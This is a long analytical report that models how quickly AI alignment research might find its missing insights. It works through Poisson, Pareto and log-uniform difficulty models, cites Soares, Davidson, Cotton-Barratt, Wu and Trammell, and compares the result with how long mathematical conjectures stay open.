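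The 9 per cent figure assumes that each of the four searches has as many people as the single search had. Suppose instead that the field has only enough people for one full search, and that the chance of finding an insight is proportional to the number of people looking for it. If they split into four teams, and each team that succeeds joins the remaining ones, the chance goes back to 0.9 per cent, the same as if they had looked for the insights one after another. If the successful teams stop working instead, the chance is about 0.1 per cent (own arithmetic). Working in parallel therefore helps only if the field can also find more researchers.

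Four missing insights may also belong to different routes to alignment. If two routes need two insights each, and either route would be enough, the chance of completing at least one within 20 years is 35 per cent, with a full search on each (own arithmetic). A count of four missing insights is therefore compatible with a 35 per cent chance or, if all four are needed, a 0.9 per cent chance.

### The rate matters as much as the count

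The table gives the chance of finding every missing insight within 20 years when they have to come in order (own arithmetic).

| Missing insights | One every 25 years | One every 10 years | One every 5 years | One every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% | 91% | over 99% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

With four insights missing, a rate ten times higher raises the chance from 0.9 per cent to 96 per cent. Assuming three or five missing insights instead of four would change the chance much less.

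The range of rates in the table is realistic. Agent foundations has produced about one notable result every two and a half years since 2009, so the last column applies if each of those results is as big as a missing insight. If only updateless decision theory and logical induction count, the rate is one every eight or nine years, and the chance is about 20 per cent (own arithmetic).

Cases with the same average total wait have similar chances of meeting a deadline close to that average. Two insights at ten years each, four at five years and eight at two and a half all take 20 years on average, and their chances of finishing within 20 years are between 55 and 59 per cent. The number of insights matters a great deal when the deadline is well short of the average. One huge insight with an average wait of 100 years has an 18 per cent chance of arriving within 20, while four insights averaging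 25 years each have a 0.9 per cent chance of all arriving in that time (own arithmetic), because that takes four strokes of luck instead of one.

Dividing one missing insight into four parts makes an early solution look about 20 times less likely, a reduction that is justified only if the parts arrive independently.

People who aren't sure of the count should work out the chance of finishing in time for each possible number, then average those chances, weighted by how likely each number is. If one, two, three and four missing insights are equally likely, and insights take an average of 25 years each, the chance of finishing in 20 years is 20 per cent. More than two thirds of that comes from the case where only one is missing (own arithmetic). A funder with a short deadline should therefore care most about the lowest plausible count, even if she doesn't think it is the most likely.

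### Steps that cannot be hurried

Soares used a different model in 2022. He supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be divided into pieces that take five years each. In principle, 180 people could do all 900 in five years. He thought that, more realistically, 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that each need at least 25 years of serial time, however many people are available.

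If very capable AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but only if work on all four pieces starts now and runs in parallel. Done one after another, they would take a century. Soares was replying to researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more. In his example, work that makes AI arrive two years sooner makes alignment impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the other research.

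In the random model, with an average of 25 years per insight and four full searches at once, the chance of finding all four insights is 17 per cent after 26 years and 15 per cent after 24. Losing two years therefore lowers the chance by about three percentage points before rounding (own arithmetic). That is a serious loss, but someone could reasonably accept it in return for 900 person-years of useful research. Under Soares's fixed minimum, no amount of such research would justify losing those two years.

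The two models can also be combined. Suppose each insight needs at least ten years, followed by a random wait that averages another 15, so that the average is still 25. The chance of finding all four is then 14 per cent after 24 years and about 19 per cent after 26. If the insights have to come in order, their minimum times add up, so even a modest minimum can rule out a short deadline if there are enough steps. With four, there is no chance of finding them all before year 40 (own arithmetic).

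Soares has two main reasons for expecting a minimum number of years. He doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity without spending several years rebuilding the relevant concepts, and a crowd can't do that faster than one person. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which are replaced by a new generation that has learned the technical tools from the old one and is young enough to see the subject differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however large the field is. He considers even 25 years optimistic for that kind of change.

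He doesn't think all alignment research is like this. If people could build minds that were fairly easy to understand, many researchers could study one in parallel. His rule of thumb is that work close to observing today's systems divides easily among many people, while work that needs a good theory does not.

One objection is that his historical examples all come from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineers have often made much faster progress when a war brought them more people and money. The reply is that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once someone has worked out the framework, many engineers could help apply it. This is a good reply if one already accepts that alignment needs a framework, which Drexler and Christiano don't.

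It may also be impossible to tell in advance which work is serial. Researchers might need the results of much ordinary research to learn which deep problem to spend 25 years on. Some of the serial work may also depend on which systems exist to study. People can't interpret the internal features of small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits, but the features of larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense to them. A theorist who began before the larger networks existed might have worked for years without making progress, so the minimum time would depend partly on when the work started (own inference).

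Others doubt that the field has to finish the serial work before very capable AI arrives. People might develop methods that are good enough to align the next system, use that system to improve the methods, and repeat this for each later system. This works only if AI improves gradually and companies agree not to build anything they can't yet align.

An AI that thinks faster than people could also shorten the minimums. If a train of thought takes one person at least 25 years, a trustworthy system that thought ten times faster would need two and a half years, unless it had to wait for slow experiments (own inference). Soares's argument therefore requires such a system to arrive too late or be too untrustworthy to do the work.

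A fixed minimum time is hard to confirm from history. Past cases show how long people took, including delays from distractions, lack of interest and bad luck. If a problem took 30 years, the minimum was at most 30 years and may have been less. The shortest time on record for similar problems would be a better guide, but only if the problems really were similar (own inference).

### When nobody knows the rate

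So far the rate of insights has been a given number. Nobody knows the rate for alignment, so it makes more sense to consider many possible rates and treat the years without a solution as evidence against the high ones.

A solution might have an average wait of 10 years or of 100, and before the search begins both seem equally likely. After 26 years without success, the 10-year figure looks doubtful, because it implies only a 7 per cent chance of failing for so long, compared with 77 per cent for the 100-year figure. The odds are now about ten to one in favour of the longer wait. The chance of a solution in the following ten years has dropped from 36 per cent at the start to 14 per cent (own arithmetic) because the belief about which rate is right has changed, although the rates themselves have not.

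The same calculation works for every possible rate at once. Call the rate *λ* and give each value a starting weight of *λ*<sup>*a*−1</sup>. With *a* = 1, equal ranges of the rate get equal weight, and a smaller *a* puts more weight on slow rates. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of no success in *T* years is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>, so that multiplies the weight after *T* years of failure. The chance that the problem stays unsolved for another *t* years is the average of e<sup>−*λt*</sup> under the new weights:

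chance of staying unsolved = ∫*λ*<sup>*a*−1</sup>e<sup>−*λ*(*T*+*t*)</sup>d*λ* ÷ ∫*λ*<sup>*a*−1</sup>e<sup>−*λT*</sup>d*λ*

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The top one equals a constant divided by (*T*+*t*)<sup>*a*</sup>, and the bottom one equals the same constant divided by *T*<sup>*a*</sup>. The constant cancels, which leaves:

chance of staying unsolved = (*T*/(*T*+*t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

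This is a Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) applied it to AGI, citing an unknown constant rate as one reason for choosing it. They wanted to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work was left, rather than when AGI would arrive. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced their work, compares that point to a plane starting to taxi to the runway.

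Alignment researchers who had reached the taxiing stage would know which insights were missing, so their count would be useful. Before then, forecasting with the formula may be more honest than counting insights (own inference).

MIRI began in 2000 under another name, so a search for a solution to alignment that started then has lasted 26 years. With *a* = 1, the chance of solving alignment in the next ten years is 1 − 26/36, or 28 per cent. With *a* = 0.5, it is 15 per cent. If those ten years pass without a solution, the chance for the following ten falls from 28 to 22 per cent with *a* = 1 (own arithmetic).

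Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution should lead people to emphasise short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. With *a* = 1, the median wait for alignment is another 26 years. A bell curve centred on 26 years, with a standard deviation of 10, would put only about 5 per cent of the probability on the first ten years, compared with 28 per cent for the Pareto (own arithmetic). The Pareto also gives far more weight to waits of a century or more. With *a* = 1 or less, long waits have so much weight that the average wait is infinite, so the average is not a useful estimate, although the median still is.

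The formula does not include the number of missing insights. Someone who thinks alignment lacks one insight and someone who thinks it lacks twenty would get the same forecast if they agreed on *T* and *a*.

Suppose the field has searched for *T* years without finding any of the insights it needs, and that the insights must come in order and all arrive at the same unknown rate. With *a* = 1, the chance of finding the next one within *t* years is *t*/(*T*+*t*), and the chance of finding *k* of them is that fraction to the power *k*. After 25 years of failure, the expected rate is one insight every 25 years, as in the earlier example. But not knowing the rate lowers the chance of finding one insight in the next 20 years from 55 to 44 per cent, and raises the chance of finding four from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, because the rate might be much higher than expected (own arithmetic).

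### The start date and the starting belief

The formula depends on when the search began. If serious work on alignment began with MIRI's 2014 agenda, *T* is 12, and the chance of a solution in the next ten years rises to 45 per cent with *a* = 1. If it began in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines pursuing the wrong purpose, *T* is 66 and the chance is 13 per cent (own arithmetic). The chance is higher for a younger field because it has had less time to fail, so high rates of success still look possible.

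Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a deeper problem while studying when AGI might arrive. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is how often it has risen. If it has risen on each of *N* days, the rule gives a probability of (*N*+1)/(*N*+2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

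Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI. After 64 failed trials, counted from 1956, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036. The Pareto formula with *a* = 1 also gives 20 per cent (own arithmetic), because it is nearly the same calculation.

Laplace's rule also gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, under this rule the founders of AI research in 1956 should have given AGI a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson compares using the rule to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will last another month. That guess ignores what we already know, which is that most buildings last much longer.

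Davidson fixes this by choosing a more sensible chance of success for the first year and then updating it after each year of failure. With one imagined success (*a* = 1), a starting chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, because more imagined successes represent a firmer belief in the starting chance. He chose the starting chance by looking at groups of similar projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build, and preferred a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

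With one imagined success, a starting chance of 1 in 100 has the same effect as adding 99 years of failure before the search began. The same method gives these chances for alignment in the next ten years, counting from 2000 (own arithmetic):

| Starting belief | Chance of a solution in 10 years |
|---|---|
| Pareto, *a* = 1 | 28% |
| Pareto, *a* = 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 in the first year | 7% |
| 1 in 300 in the first year | 3% |
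| 1 in 1,000 in the first year | 1% |

The 26 years of failure make little difference to the last two rows, because anyone who started with such low chances already expected the search to take centuries. The result depends mainly on the comparison with other projects. Davidson says the same about his own forecast and admits that his choice of comparisons was highly subjective. There is also no obvious reason to put AGI and alignment in the same group, so the table shows how much the answer depends on the comparison chosen, not which row is right. Another possible comparison is how long mathematicians have taken to settle their conjectures.

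Some people doubt that counting trials makes sense. In the discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader called the assumption of independent trials with a constant chance of success "utterly wrong" and the method useless. Another replied that Davidson relaxes the assumption in some versions, and that doing so has little effect because the result depends mostly on the chance of success in the first year. The second reader is right about the arithmetic, but also concedes that we learn fairly little from years of failure, which leaves the method dependent on its comparisons.

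A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* connected the method to the physicist J. Richard Gott, who argued that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment in its existence should expect it to last about as long as it already has. The reader added that people who ask about AI are not spread evenly over time. If their number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. Technical AI safety grew from about 300 to 600 people between 2022 and 2025, so the same argument would give even odds of solving alignment within about three years. It would also have given even odds before every earlier doubling, and none of those doublings brought a solution (own inference).

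Davidson also tried versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. This lowered the chance of success in the early decades, as the Erlang and slowest-of-several calculations would suggest. It hardly changed the forecast for 2036, and if anything raised it a little, because these versions leave open how many of the achievements researchers had already made by 2020. Perhaps only the last one was left. An insight count for alignment is a count of what remains, so it could change the forecast a good deal if anyone had grounds to believe it. Davidson named uncertainty about the number of achievements as one of the most interesting things to model next.

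### The Median Group's model

A 2018 model of AGI by the Median Group, a small research organisation, is the closest anyone has come to forecasting with a real count of insights. The group assumed that AI progresses by accumulating insights, which it defined as fundamental advances in understanding that allow a system to do more with the same resources. It wanted to distinguish these from gains due to more computing power.

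It then compiled a list of past insights and their discoverers. A reply in *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML* describes the list as an attempt to include every conceptual breakthrough in AI above a certain significance. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the list goes back to China's Han dynasty, around two thousand years ago. Users of the model guess what percentage of all the insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take to find.

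In a simplified version of this calculation, suppose the list has 200 insights, the user guesses that they are 80 per cent of the total, and new ones arrive at two a year. The total is then 250, so 50 are missing and will take 25 years. A guess of 50 per cent would leave 200 missing, which would take 100 years, and a guess of 95 per cent would leave about 10, which would take about five years (own illustration).

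This avoids the problem of units that an ordinary insight count has. The user guesses only a percentage, so the past and missing insights are automatically the same size.

If insights have arrived at a steady rate since the field began, the forecast depends only on the field's age and the guessed share of insights already found, so improving the list would not change it. Dearnaley guessed that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done after 25 years. If that were true of its insights, and they kept arriving at the same average rate, the field would need another 100 to 225 years (own arithmetic), whether it had found ten insights so far or a thousand.

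A dated list of insights becomes useful when the rate of insights has changed. If most insights are recent, the next ones will probably arrive faster than the long-run average suggests, and only a dated list can show that. *More Insight Timelines* proposes making such a list for alignment and judging the relative importance of each insight. It suggests the list would help people forecast progress and see how much academics and others outside the effective altruism movement contribute. If outsiders had produced most of the important ideas, a rate based on the 600 or so people in technical AI safety would be misleading.

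Researchers would have to agree on a standard for which insights to list and apply it to failed ideas as well as famous ones, or the weights would only measure reputation. Researchers would also have to show that the listed insights are steps towards alignment, which nobody has yet done for logical induction or natural latents.

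## From a number of insights to an amount of research

Cotton-Barratt offered a simple way to estimate how much more likely a solution becomes if a funder pays for twice as much research. He assumes that every problem has a difficulty threshold, a total amount of effort at which researchers solve it completely, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows the threshold in advance. He therefore gives equal probability to every doubling of it between the lowest plausible value, *x*, and the highest, *y*, which is called a log-uniform prior. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then:

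chance of success by effort *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose alignment will take between 100 and a million person-years, with a 25 per cent chance of success by 1,000 person-years, 50 per cent by 10,000 and 75 per cent by 100,000. Each doubling of the research then adds about 7.5 percentage points (own arithmetic), so going from 100 to 200 person-years raises the chance of success as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

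Past failure rules out the low thresholds. If the field has already spent 10,000 person-years, which is within Dearnaley's range, the threshold must be between 10,000 and a million, and the next doubling of total effort has a 15 per cent chance of success. The current 600 or so researchers would need about 17 years to double the total, or about seven if their number keeps doubling every three years (own arithmetic).

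These figures depend on the upper limit. If alignment could take up to ten million person-years, the next doubling has only a 10 per cent chance of success (own arithmetic). The Pareto distribution needs no upper limit, but it needs an estimate of how quickly the chance of success declines. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can judge the highest plausible difficulty more easily than that rate of decline.

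Alignment might also be impossible. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project article, Cotton-Barratt said to handle this by multiplying by the chance that the problem can be solved at all. That chance should fall as research fails to find a solution. Someone who began with 80 per cent confidence that alignment was possible should have 67 per cent after 10,000 person-years without success, and should give the next doubling of effort a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 15 (own arithmetic).

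In the model, all effort is alike, which Cotton-Barratt admits is a simplification. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says solving time isn't a great way to think about difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for a problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would be less motivated and would fiddle around instead of relying on the few techniques that contests use.

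Doublings are also not equally useful when people know something about the work. Suppose alignment needs one idea of unknown difficulty and then 50,000 person-years of routine engineering. The first 50,000 person-years can't complete the work, even if researchers find the idea immediately. The model therefore fits the search for a missing insight better than it fits alignment as a whole (own inference).

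It also shows why a single best guess is misleading. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applied the same model to problems where only a complete solution has value, and gave alignment as a possible example. If the field will reach 12,000 person-years anyway and a funder is sure that alignment takes 15,000, paying for another 4,000 looks decisive. With the range of 100 to a million, it adds about three percentage points to the chance of success (own arithmetic). Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make work look less useful than it is. A funder who is sure that alignment takes 100,000 person-years would see no point in those 4,000, though with the same range they still add three points.

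### Three thresholds instead of one

Now suppose alignment lacks three insights, each with its own threshold between 100 and a million person-years, and that funders put equal effort into all three. After 10,000 person-years on each, the field has a 50 per cent chance of having found any given insight, but only a 12.5 per cent chance of having found all three. The table shows the effect of doubling the effort at different stages (own arithmetic).

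| Effort on each insight | Chance of each | Chance of all three | After doubling the effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630 person-years | 20% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 person-years | 50% | 12.5% | 19% | 6.5 points |
| 158,000 person-years | 80% | 51% | 67% | 16 points |

If only one insight were missing, the gain would be 7.5 points in every row. With three missing, an early doubling adds little because the other two insights are probably still missing, while a late doubling adds about twice as much.

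Late doublings also take much more work. The one in the last row takes 475,000 person-years, compared with 30,000 for the one above it. If one insight is missing, a person-year of work is most valuable at the very beginning. If three are missing, it is most valuable once each has received about 740 person-years, and if eight are missing, once each has received about 110,000 (own arithmetic). A small funder who thinks many insights are missing should therefore care a great deal about whether others will pay for the rest of the work.

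The table assumes that people who find one insight don't help with the others. If they do, 30,000 person-years in total gives a 20 per cent chance of finding all three, instead of 12.5 per cent. The same effort on a single missing insight would give a 62 per cent chance of finding it (own arithmetic).

The three thresholds may also be related. If alignment is either easy throughout or hard throughout, so that the insights are always equally difficult, the chance of finding all three after 10,000 person-years on each is 50 per cent, the same as for one. The number of insights then affects the total research needed, but not the chance of finding them all with a given amount of research on each.

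A more serious problem for counting is that, as Cotton-Barratt warns, one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty. Three independent thresholds between 100 and a million person-years will typically be about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If researchers find the two easier insights first, the count falls from three to one, but about 90 per cent of the work remains (own arithmetic).

For the same reason, the difficulty isn't proportional to the length of the list. The hardest of three insights typically needs about 100,000 person-years, and the hardest of eight about 360,000 (own arithmetic). Estimating the difficulty of the hardest missing insight, if possible, would be more informative than counting the easier ones.

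### Whether effort buys insights

This arithmetic assumes that enough effort will produce an insight. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, assumed as a baseline that doubling the resources for a problem gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need a thousand times the resources for the same 10 per cent chance. Kwa thought most problems that people can solve in theory are easier than that, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question about prime numbers.

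Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a plan of attack, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. A problem that lacks a conceptual insight can likewise seem to offer no way to begin.

Readers of Kwa's article discussed a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One argued that the student should expect at least a 3 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours unless there is strong evidence against this, such as the problem using concepts the student has tried and failed to understand. Another thought less than 1 per cent was reasonable if the student couldn't learn anything new, since they would probably have tried every tool they knew. Similarly, if alignment researchers couldn't reach the missing insight with their current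 tools, more hours would help only if they spent some of them developing new ones (own inference).

The history of science offers some evidence that effort produces discoveries, though later ones require more effort. In a later article, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. Each doubling of a field's total resources therefore yields roughly the same number of discoveries.

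Young fields may do better. Cotton-Barratt also cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields he found the same pattern Rescher had found, but in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total.

Suppose a field has produced seven major results and needs three more. If results grow with the square root of effort, its total effort has to roughly double, since (10/7)<sup>2</sup> is about 2. If the field is mature and each doubling of total effort yields one result, its total effort has to grow eightfold (own arithmetic). But Cotton-Barratt notes that first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

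His theoretical explanation for the pattern also assumes that no single discovery is far bigger than the rest. For fields where one might be far bigger, he recommends going back to the model with a single unknown threshold. People who think alignment depends on a few breakthroughs are describing such a field, so they can take little reassurance from Rescher's pattern.

Soares doubts that a larger field would help much, because he thinks alignment researchers don't "stack". Each new researcher mostly makes another separate attempt at the problem and does little to speed up the existing ones. One reader who had worked in academia wasn't surprised. He put the odds at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers would see a new problem the same way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He thought ten or so new researchers were too few to expect a match.

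The effect of stacking depends strongly on the number of missing insights. Suppose each of 20 researchers has a 10 per cent chance of finding any particular insight. If only one is missing, the chance that somebody finds it is 88 per cent. If three are missing and the researchers can use each other's ideas, the chance of finding all three is 68 per cent. If they can't, one person has to find all three alone, and the chance falls to 2 per cent (own arithmetic).

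Separate attempts can still be worth funding. One suggestion was to set up a hundred or even a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and expect about 1 per cent of them to succeed. If a hundred teams each have an independent 1 per cent chance, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But their chances may not be independent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the problem is beyond all of them, and otherwise each has an independent 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 43 per cent. Even a thousand teams can't raise it above 50 per cent (own arithmetic).

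More attempts can also make the first success come sooner, up to a point. Suppose each researcher would need between 10 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one researcher takes 25 years, the fastest of nine takes 13, and the fastest of 99 takes a little over 10 (own arithmetic). Adding the last 90 researchers saves less than three years, because none of them can finish in under 10.

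Some readers therefore proposed making the best researchers faster instead of hiring more. Assistants could take over their chores, and experts in other subjects could answer their questions so they wouldn't have to search the literature. This might shorten the minimum time, although nobody estimated by how much.

### Failed approaches and hard problems

When a team fails, it may have chosen a bad approach, or the problem may be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) works out what someone should do when they can't tell which. In its model, a solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds after a random time that is shorter on average if the problem is easy.

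A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach the same amount of effort and then abandon it for good. A solver who doesn't know should sometimes return to an earlier approach. When a second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, and on a hard problem even a valid first approach could easily have failed with the effort it received. The best policy is then to work on the first approach for a while, give the second the same effort, and divide further effort between the two before trying a third. The amount of effort each approach gets before the solver looks for a new one rises every time.

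Wu gives an example in which three quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. One unit of time is the average time a valid approach takes on a hard problem. The solver switches from the first approach to a second at time 1.06, when the chance that the first is valid has fallen from 75 to 41 per cent. The second has still not succeeded by time 2.12, which raises the chance that the first is valid to 43 per cent (own arithmetic). The solver then works on both until 2.25 and starts a third.

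Researchers might revisit MIRI's failed search for an agent that lets people shut it down, which Yudkowsky and Christiano interpret differently. In Wu's model, later failures on other approaches would be a reason to try it again (own inference).

A very long failure is weak evidence about how hard a problem is. In the same example, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 69 per cent when two approaches have each had 1.06 units of effort. It then falls to 57 per cent after three units each and 51 per cent after five (own arithmetic). By then both approaches are probably flawed, and working on a flawed approach gives no information about how hard the problem is.

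Wu's model has a single breakthrough, but the same reasoning applies to the number of missing insights. Suppose one or three insights are missing, with equal probability. They must be found in order, and each takes 25 years on average if the field is looking in the right place. After 26 years without a solution, the chance that there were three rises to 72 per cent. It rises to only 59 per cent if there is also an even chance that the whole field has been using a flawed approach, and to 53 per cent if the chance of a flawed approach is 80 per cent (own arithmetic). Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that many insights are missing, unless the field has tried a wide range of approaches.

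Funding can narrow that range. Wu also considers an investor who can't see what an entrepreneur is working on and can offer only a share of the reward for success. The entrepreneur does all the work of thinking of new approaches but gets only part of the benefit, so they spend too long on each approach. An alignment researcher with a grant and a reputation tied to one method might do the same, and the field would then have tried fewer ideas than its age suggests (own inference).

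### When AI multiplies the researchers

AI could soon supply far more researchers than any funder could hire. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such forecasts usually leave out how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. A second identical factory can double a company's output of robots, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing.

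Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, treats the amount of useful research as the smaller of the amount of labour available and the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine. Some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra computers let researchers run more of them but not finish any one sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results.

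This limit could matter a great deal to a field that suddenly grew. Suppose alignment has taken 10,000 person-years so far and its threshold is no higher than a million. Another year of work by 600 researchers has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching it. If AI provides the equivalent of 60,000 researchers, the chance is 42 per cent, but if the field can use only 6,000 of them at once, it is 10 per cent (own arithmetic).

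Over a longer period, the pace of progress depends on how quickly the tools for dividing work improve. If they keep up with the growth in AI researchers, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later. If they improve even more slowly, AI may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which is likely. He was writing about research in general and AI development in particular, so applying this to alignment extrapolates from his argument.

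AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies also share the same biases. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of a model would then amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, at least until developers learn to make AI teams more varied.

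Some of the division of work may also be avoidable. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a discussion with Trammell, another speaker says that people on a big project often have only a faint understanding of how their part fits the whole. Trammell replies that AI minds could get bigger, so one integrated mind could replace several separate employees. If Soares is right that researchers don't stack, one mind that can hold the whole problem would be more useful for finding insights than many small ones (own inference).

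Work that only people can do could hold up even perfectly coordinated AI researchers. In one scenario in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of such tasks shrinks so slowly that they eventually determine how fast research goes. If people have to do a tenth of the work in sequence, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole by at most a factor of ten (own arithmetic). In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The speed of that spread is hardest to predict for tasks that produce new ideas.

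Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two instead thought that AI could easily produce large numbers of ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. If they are right, using many more AIs as researchers would give alignment many more candidate insights without making it much easier to recognise the right one.

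*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a more pessimistic possibility, which it calls the "Abstraction Barrier". AI systems that learn mainly from what people have written and made may be unable to go beyond existing concepts. If so, a thousandfold increase in AI labour could complete the incremental work in alignment without reducing the number of missing insights (own inference). The barrier is only a hypothesis, and the paper also argues that automation could raise research output far more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it.

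Trammell suggests measuring the limits on parallel work directly. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work. To learn whether extra agents also bring insights, researchers would need problems that require a new idea but have answers people can check. Open mathematical conjectures are an obvious choice (own inference).

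## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but not proved. Mathematicians usually know when a conjecture was proposed and whether anyone has settled it since, so conjectures are one of the few kinds of open problem with a measurable waiting time. Three studies used those times to estimate how long a hard theoretical question takes to answer. Two of them also forecast when someone would solve P versus NP, the computer science question on Olah's scale.

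### Three studies

Arbesman and Courtland published the first in *New Scientist* in December 2010. They worked out how long 18 solved problems had stayed open and used the spread of those times to estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. The question dates from 1971, so it would have been open for 53 years by then.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) recounts that one reader objected that the forecast's sample contained only solved problems. A critic in a later issue added that there were now far more mathematicians, with better tools, so old waiting times might not apply to the future.

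Hisano and Sornette repeated the exercise with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures. They found dates for 144, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. For each settled conjecture they recorded the time from statement to solution, and for each open one its age so far. They then simulated histories of mathematics in which people state conjectures at a growing rate and prove each one after a random time, and looked for the distribution of times that best reproduced the real list. In the simplest model that fitted, a conjecture has a constant 1 per cent chance of being proved each year, so a proof takes 100 years on average. Under this model, P versus NP had a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024.

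The research group AI Impacts drew up its own list of mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that a curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, where the half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of open problems to be resolved.

AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an open conjecture for as many years as it has existed and then drops it. For example, two of four conjectures might be solved, after 10 and 30 years, while the other two are still open at ages 20 and 40 (own illustration). At year 10, one of the four is solved, so the estimated share still open is 75 per cent. The 20-year-old conjecture leaves the count at year 20, because nobody knows what will happen to it later. At year 30, one of the remaining two is solved, which halves the share to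 37.5 per cent. Looking only at the two solved conjectures would suggest that none stays open longer than 30 years.

Hisano and Sornette's 100 years is an average and Bergal's 117 years is a half-life, so the estimates are much further apart than they look. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, half of the conjectures are solved within 69 per cent of the average wait. Hisano and Sornette's average is therefore equivalent to a half-life of about 69 years, and Bergal's half-life to an average of about 169 years.

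| Study | Problems | Half-life | Average wait | P versus NP solved by 2024, counting from 1971 | The same, if still open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 18, all solved | 53 years | 76 years | 50% | 15% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 144, 60 solved | 69 years | 100 years | 41% | 11% |
| Bergal | Solved and open, from Wikipedia | 117 years | 169 years | 27% | 7% |

The 50 and 41 per cent, the 100-year average and the 117-year half-life come from the studies. The other figures are this report's own calculations, and the one in the first row assumes that the 50 per cent reflects a constant yearly chance.

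Hisano and Sornette say that their 41 per cent also allows for the growing number of mathematicians. But a constant 1 per cent chance of a proof each year from 1971 to 2024 gives the same figure, and that period includes the 41 years up to 2012. Anyone making the forecast in 2012 already knew that no proof had come in those years, so the relevant number was the 11 per cent for 2012 to 2024.

### What the lists leave out

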